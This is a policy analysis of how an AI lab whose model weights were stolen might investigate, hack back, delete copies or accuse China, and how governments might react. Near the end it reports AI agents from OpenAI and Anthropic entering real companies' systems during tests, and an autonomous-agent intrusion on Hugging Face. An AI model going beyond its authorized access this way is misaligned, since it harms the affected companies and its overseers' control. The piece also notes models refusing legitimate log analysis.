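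Acting quickly helps the lab most while the thief is still copying the weights out of the lab's network. The copying may be slow because the thief wants to avoid attention or because the lab limits how much data can leave. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes about nine days, so a lab that notices the theft after five days can cut the connection with almost half of the file still uncopied.

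A thief with a full copy also needs hardware to run it. Running this model at normal speed takes about a terabyte of fast memory, which usually means several advanced AI chips. The US government may therefore have more influence over how widely a Chinese group can use the model than over whether it keeps the copy. Chip restrictions would hurt a company trying to serve millions of users much more than an intelligence agency that needs only a few machines.

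### Studying its own records

The lab would start with its own logs, as Google did. They can show when the weights left, how much data was sent and where it went. The US government would want the results, and neither the host country nor China would have grounds to complain, because the lab would not have accessed anyone else's machine. Sophos found the firewall in Chengdu by searching data its own products had sent back, and China is not known to have objected.

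AI agents can speed up this work. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Its team first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own machines. A frontier lab could presumably give its security staff a version of its own model that does not refuse such work.

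The logs would not show whether the thief had moved the weights to another machine. A beacon might, but it would be hard to hide in a weights file, which consists mostly of numbers rather than instructions that a computer runs. The lab would have a better chance of hiding a beacon in documents stored alongside the weights, but it would send no signal if the thief opened them on a machine without an internet connection.

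### Asking the hosting company

The lab could next call the company that owns the server, as the Justice Department advises. If the company wanted to help, it could disconnect the server and save a copy of its disk within hours. It would also have the customer's payment and login records, though the customer probably gave a false name.

The US government probably wouldn't object to a call that follows its own advice, though the FBI might want to hear from the lab first. The host country would have little reason to object either. Rackspace publicly acknowledged that Aurora's intruders had used one of its servers, and there is no sign that this caused it trouble with the authorities. The Chinese government would probably say nothing, because it would struggle to complain about a disconnected server without explaining its interest in it.

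The main risk is that the call warns the thief. A dishonest employee could tell the thief about it, and even an honest one could destroy the evidence by cleaning the machine. The company might also insist on a court order before revealing anything about a customer.

If the company agreed to help, it might even let the lab examine the server. Orin Kerr reads the CFAA as letting the person who owns or runs a computer decide who may access it. A rented server is a harder case because the customer also has some claim to control it, so it would be safer for the company's own staff to examine it and report what they found.

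### Going through the FBI and foreign courts

US officials would welcome this route most. When American prosecutors charged a Chinese hacker over the 2020 attack on Sophos firewalls, officials praised the company's help. The FBI might also want to work inside the lab. Google reportedly refused to allow it that kind of access in 2010.

Host countries would react differently. In the Sophos case, Dutch police took the attackers' server offline within two days. In that time, thieves with a one-gigabit link could have copied the weights 21 times, so the police would have secured evidence without containing the theft. A country with an inexperienced police force, or one that depended on Chinese investment, might take weeks, and the request for help might leak.

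Beijing would probably stay silent until Washington announced charges or sanctions, then complain about "long-arm jurisdiction," as it did after the charges in the Sophos case. Going to the FBI would make it harder for the two governments to treat the theft as a private commercial matter, which is how they eventually treated Google's dispute.

### Entering the server to look

The best argument for entering the server is that the evidence may soon disappear. Aurora's command-and-control servers went offline three weeks after Google noticed the intrusion, and a careful group could empty a rented machine the same day. By entering the server, the lab could see whether the weights had been copied elsewhere and where the customer had logged in from. If the local police were slow, the lab might obtain the only evidence anyone would get.

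The lab might also find that the group was stealing from other labs. Google reportedly found traces of many other victims on the Taiwan server. Warning a second lab while its weights were still being copied could prevent a theft, which would be much more useful than chasing weights the thief had already duplicated.

But if nobody with authority over the server had agreed, the lab would probably be committing a crime. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security counts hacking back to learn about an attacker's tools and intentions as an offensive measure, and thinks companies should do it only in limited circumstances, in cooperation with a government or under its authority. The lab could also damage the evidence, or misread it because a capable group can leave false clues.

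The US government would probably not prosecute a lab that only read files and quickly handed over what it found. Google's case supports that guess, but it is only one case, and Google was unusually well connected. Officials would probably not defend the intrusion publicly.

The presidential memorandum of August 2026 probably would not protect the lab. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as aimed at suspected foreign criminal groups, and the lab suspects a state. The line between criminals and states can be blurry because China also uses private contractors, and a lab might be tempted to call its intruders criminals so that the program covers them. Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, found that the memorandum gave few details, so it is hard to predict how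 officials would treat such a case.

Even with permission, companies may hesitate to hack back. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a British defense research institute's collection of reactions to the 2026 American cyber strategy, includes the view that private disruption "might work for cyber criminals, but not for states." It adds that under President Obama, the Justice Department identified a process for approving hacking back, but companies were afraid to use it. They had reason to be cautious, since American approval would not protect them from foreign law or from retaliation by the hackers.

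The lab would face the greatest legal danger in the host country. Nobody has identified the owner of the Taiwan server, and no owner complained. In the hypothetical case, the server's owner is a hosting company with lawyers and its own logs. If the company discovered the entry, it could go to the police, and the authorities in a country such as Germany, which outlaws hacking back, might feel obliged to investigate. A friendly government might prefer to complain privately to Washington, especially if it was embarrassed that the stolen weights had been on its territory.

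Beijing made no known public comment on Google's entry into the Taiwan server or on the implant that Sophos put on firewalls inside China. It would probably stay silent about a lab's entry too, since protesting about a rented server in another country would suggest that the server was its own. But it could publicize the entry later if the lab accused China.

### Deleting the copy

Deleting the weights adds a lot of risk for very little benefit. Under the CFAA, it would expose the lab to the more serious charge of causing damage. Lawfare rates technical action against an attacker's infrastructure, including retrieving data, as high risk. The FBI would also be angry to lose evidence.

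The US government's reaction is harder to predict if a lab destroys data on a foreign machine than if it only looks inside. The closest case is from 2013, when the FBI investigated whether American banks had disabled servers in Iran. The investigation ended without charges, but those servers were in a hostile country and were attacking the banks at the time. Prosecutors might be less forgiving if the machine were in an allied country and the lab acted after the theft was over.

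The host country would probably see the deletion as an attack on a local business. Hosting companies often put several customers on one machine, so a mistake could destroy another customer's files. Beijing could then point to an innocent victim, which it could not do in the earlier cases. Its mild reply when Google shut down UNC2814's operation in 2026 suggests that it might still only issue a denial. But Google had acted partly on its own cloud and, as far as is known, had not damaged a bystander's computer.

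Deletion would work only if the thief had finished copying the weights to the server but had not yet moved them anywhere else. With a fast connection, this period might last a few hours. If the weights were still arriving, the lab could stop the transfer from its own end. Even if the lab deleted the file in time, it could not be sure that no other copy existed.

The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security also discusses an alternative it calls white-hat ransomware. With legal authorization, defenders would encrypt stolen data as it passed through a bystander's machine and leave the owner a notice to contact the police. The center warns that criminals could imitate such notices to trick people. A lab would also need authorization before the thief moved the weights off that machine, and few courts could grant it that quickly.

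### Accusing China in public

The lab could accuse China at any stage without accessing anyone's computer. The US government would probably support it faster than it supported Google in 2010, since by September 2026 American agencies were willing to name six Chinese firms for copying models through distillation.

Accusing the Chinese state of theft would be more serious than accusing it of ordering the distillation, and the NSA, CISA and FBI stopped short of even the lesser accusation. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to produce proof that convinces the public. Officials might therefore confirm a theft long before they named a Chinese agency. They might also tell the lab's executives things in secret that the lab could not repeat, as reportedly happened with Google's cofounder Sergey Brin.

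The host country would mainly want to hear about the theft before the press reported it. After Google's announcement, the head of Taiwan's internet crime unit had to tell reporters that nobody had sent him the IP addresses. A lab that wanted help from a foreign police force should contact it before going public.

Beijing would deny involvement, call the charge a smear and say that Chinese law forbids hacking, as it has in some form since 2010. If Washington imposed sanctions, Beijing might threaten countermeasures, as it did in the distillation dispute.

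If a lab that had secretly entered the server explained how it knew where the weights had gone, it would be admitting to a probable crime and giving Beijing grounds for a countercharge. But outsiders would have less reason to believe its accusation without that explanation. Google never had to make this choice so openly, because it had only implied that the Chinese government was responsible.

Accusing China of the theft would probably not change its behavior much. A RAND study completed in January 2022 concluded that US responses to earlier cases of state-sponsored cyber espionage had little effect on the spies, except after the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. The lab could still use an accusation to warn other companies and press for tighter controls on chips.

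### What has changed since 2010

A lab such as Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, has much less business there for Beijing to threaten than Google had. A lab owned by a larger company may be more exposed if its parent manufactures or advertises in China. Beijing could still question or detain lab employees who travel there.

The lab would also be closer to the US government from the start than Google was. Google reportedly negotiated its agreement with the NSA after the intrusion. The White House promised in April 2026 to share intelligence about distillation with AI companies, and the NSA was publishing advice for them by September. These ties would help the lab get officials' attention quickly, but they would also make it harder to believe that the lab was a private company acting alone.

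The US government has more at stake in the weights than it had in Google's password system. Gekker and colleagues cite an October 2024 national security memorandum that made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies. They note that models developed for civilian purposes could also have military or intelligence uses. The government might therefore want to take over the investigation rather than just receive its results. Officials tolerated Google's initiative, but they might not tolerate a lab that alerted the thieves before American intelligence could watch them.

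A more public government response could backfire. Gekker and colleagues warn that openly declaring AI assets strategic could invite more attacks by advertising their value and vulnerability. They would keep the detailed plan secret and publish only a short, less specific warning. But they report that no government office is yet in charge of preparing such a plan, so a lab whose weights were stolen in late 2026 would probably have to deal with several agencies that had not agreed on what to do.

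### Whether Beijing would believe that the lab acted alone

In 2010, Chinese newspapers called Google an arm of the White House on thin evidence. Beijing would have better reasons to suspect an AI lab. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. But an official who sees these models as potential weapons might well treat a break-in by their maker as a US government operation.

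The August memorandum makes this misreading more likely. Before it, the United States officially discouraged companies from hacking back, so a lab could argue that it had acted against its government's advice. Washington is now preparing to authorize some companies to hack foreigners, and outsiders may not know which ones. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. Beijing could also make an attribution mistake, by blaming the US government for a lab's unauthorized entry into a server.

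Beijing might stay silent even if it believed that Washington was behind the entry, because a protest would draw attention to the theft. It could still retaliate in secret by breaking into the lab again or targeting its employees. A company is poorly equipped to handle such retaliation, which is a good reason to involve the government before entering any system.

Using AI agents would make the lab's account harder to believe. An agent could search a foreign server much faster than a person, but it might also go further than its instructions allowed. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real companies' systems during internal tests in 2026. After those incidents, a lab that claimed its agent had only looked around would face questions about whether it had controlled the agent and whether the entry was an investigation at all.

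The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how easily a victim could misidentify its attacker. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were responsible. A victim that had immediately blamed a foreign state and struck back could have hit another American company. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on the incident while others called for more transparency. A lab should not count on the FBI to vouch for it publicly.

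If a lab did use AI agents, it would be much safer to limit them to searching its own logs. For any work on someone else's machine, the lab would want a person to approve each step, and would want to have a complete record it could show to the host country's police.
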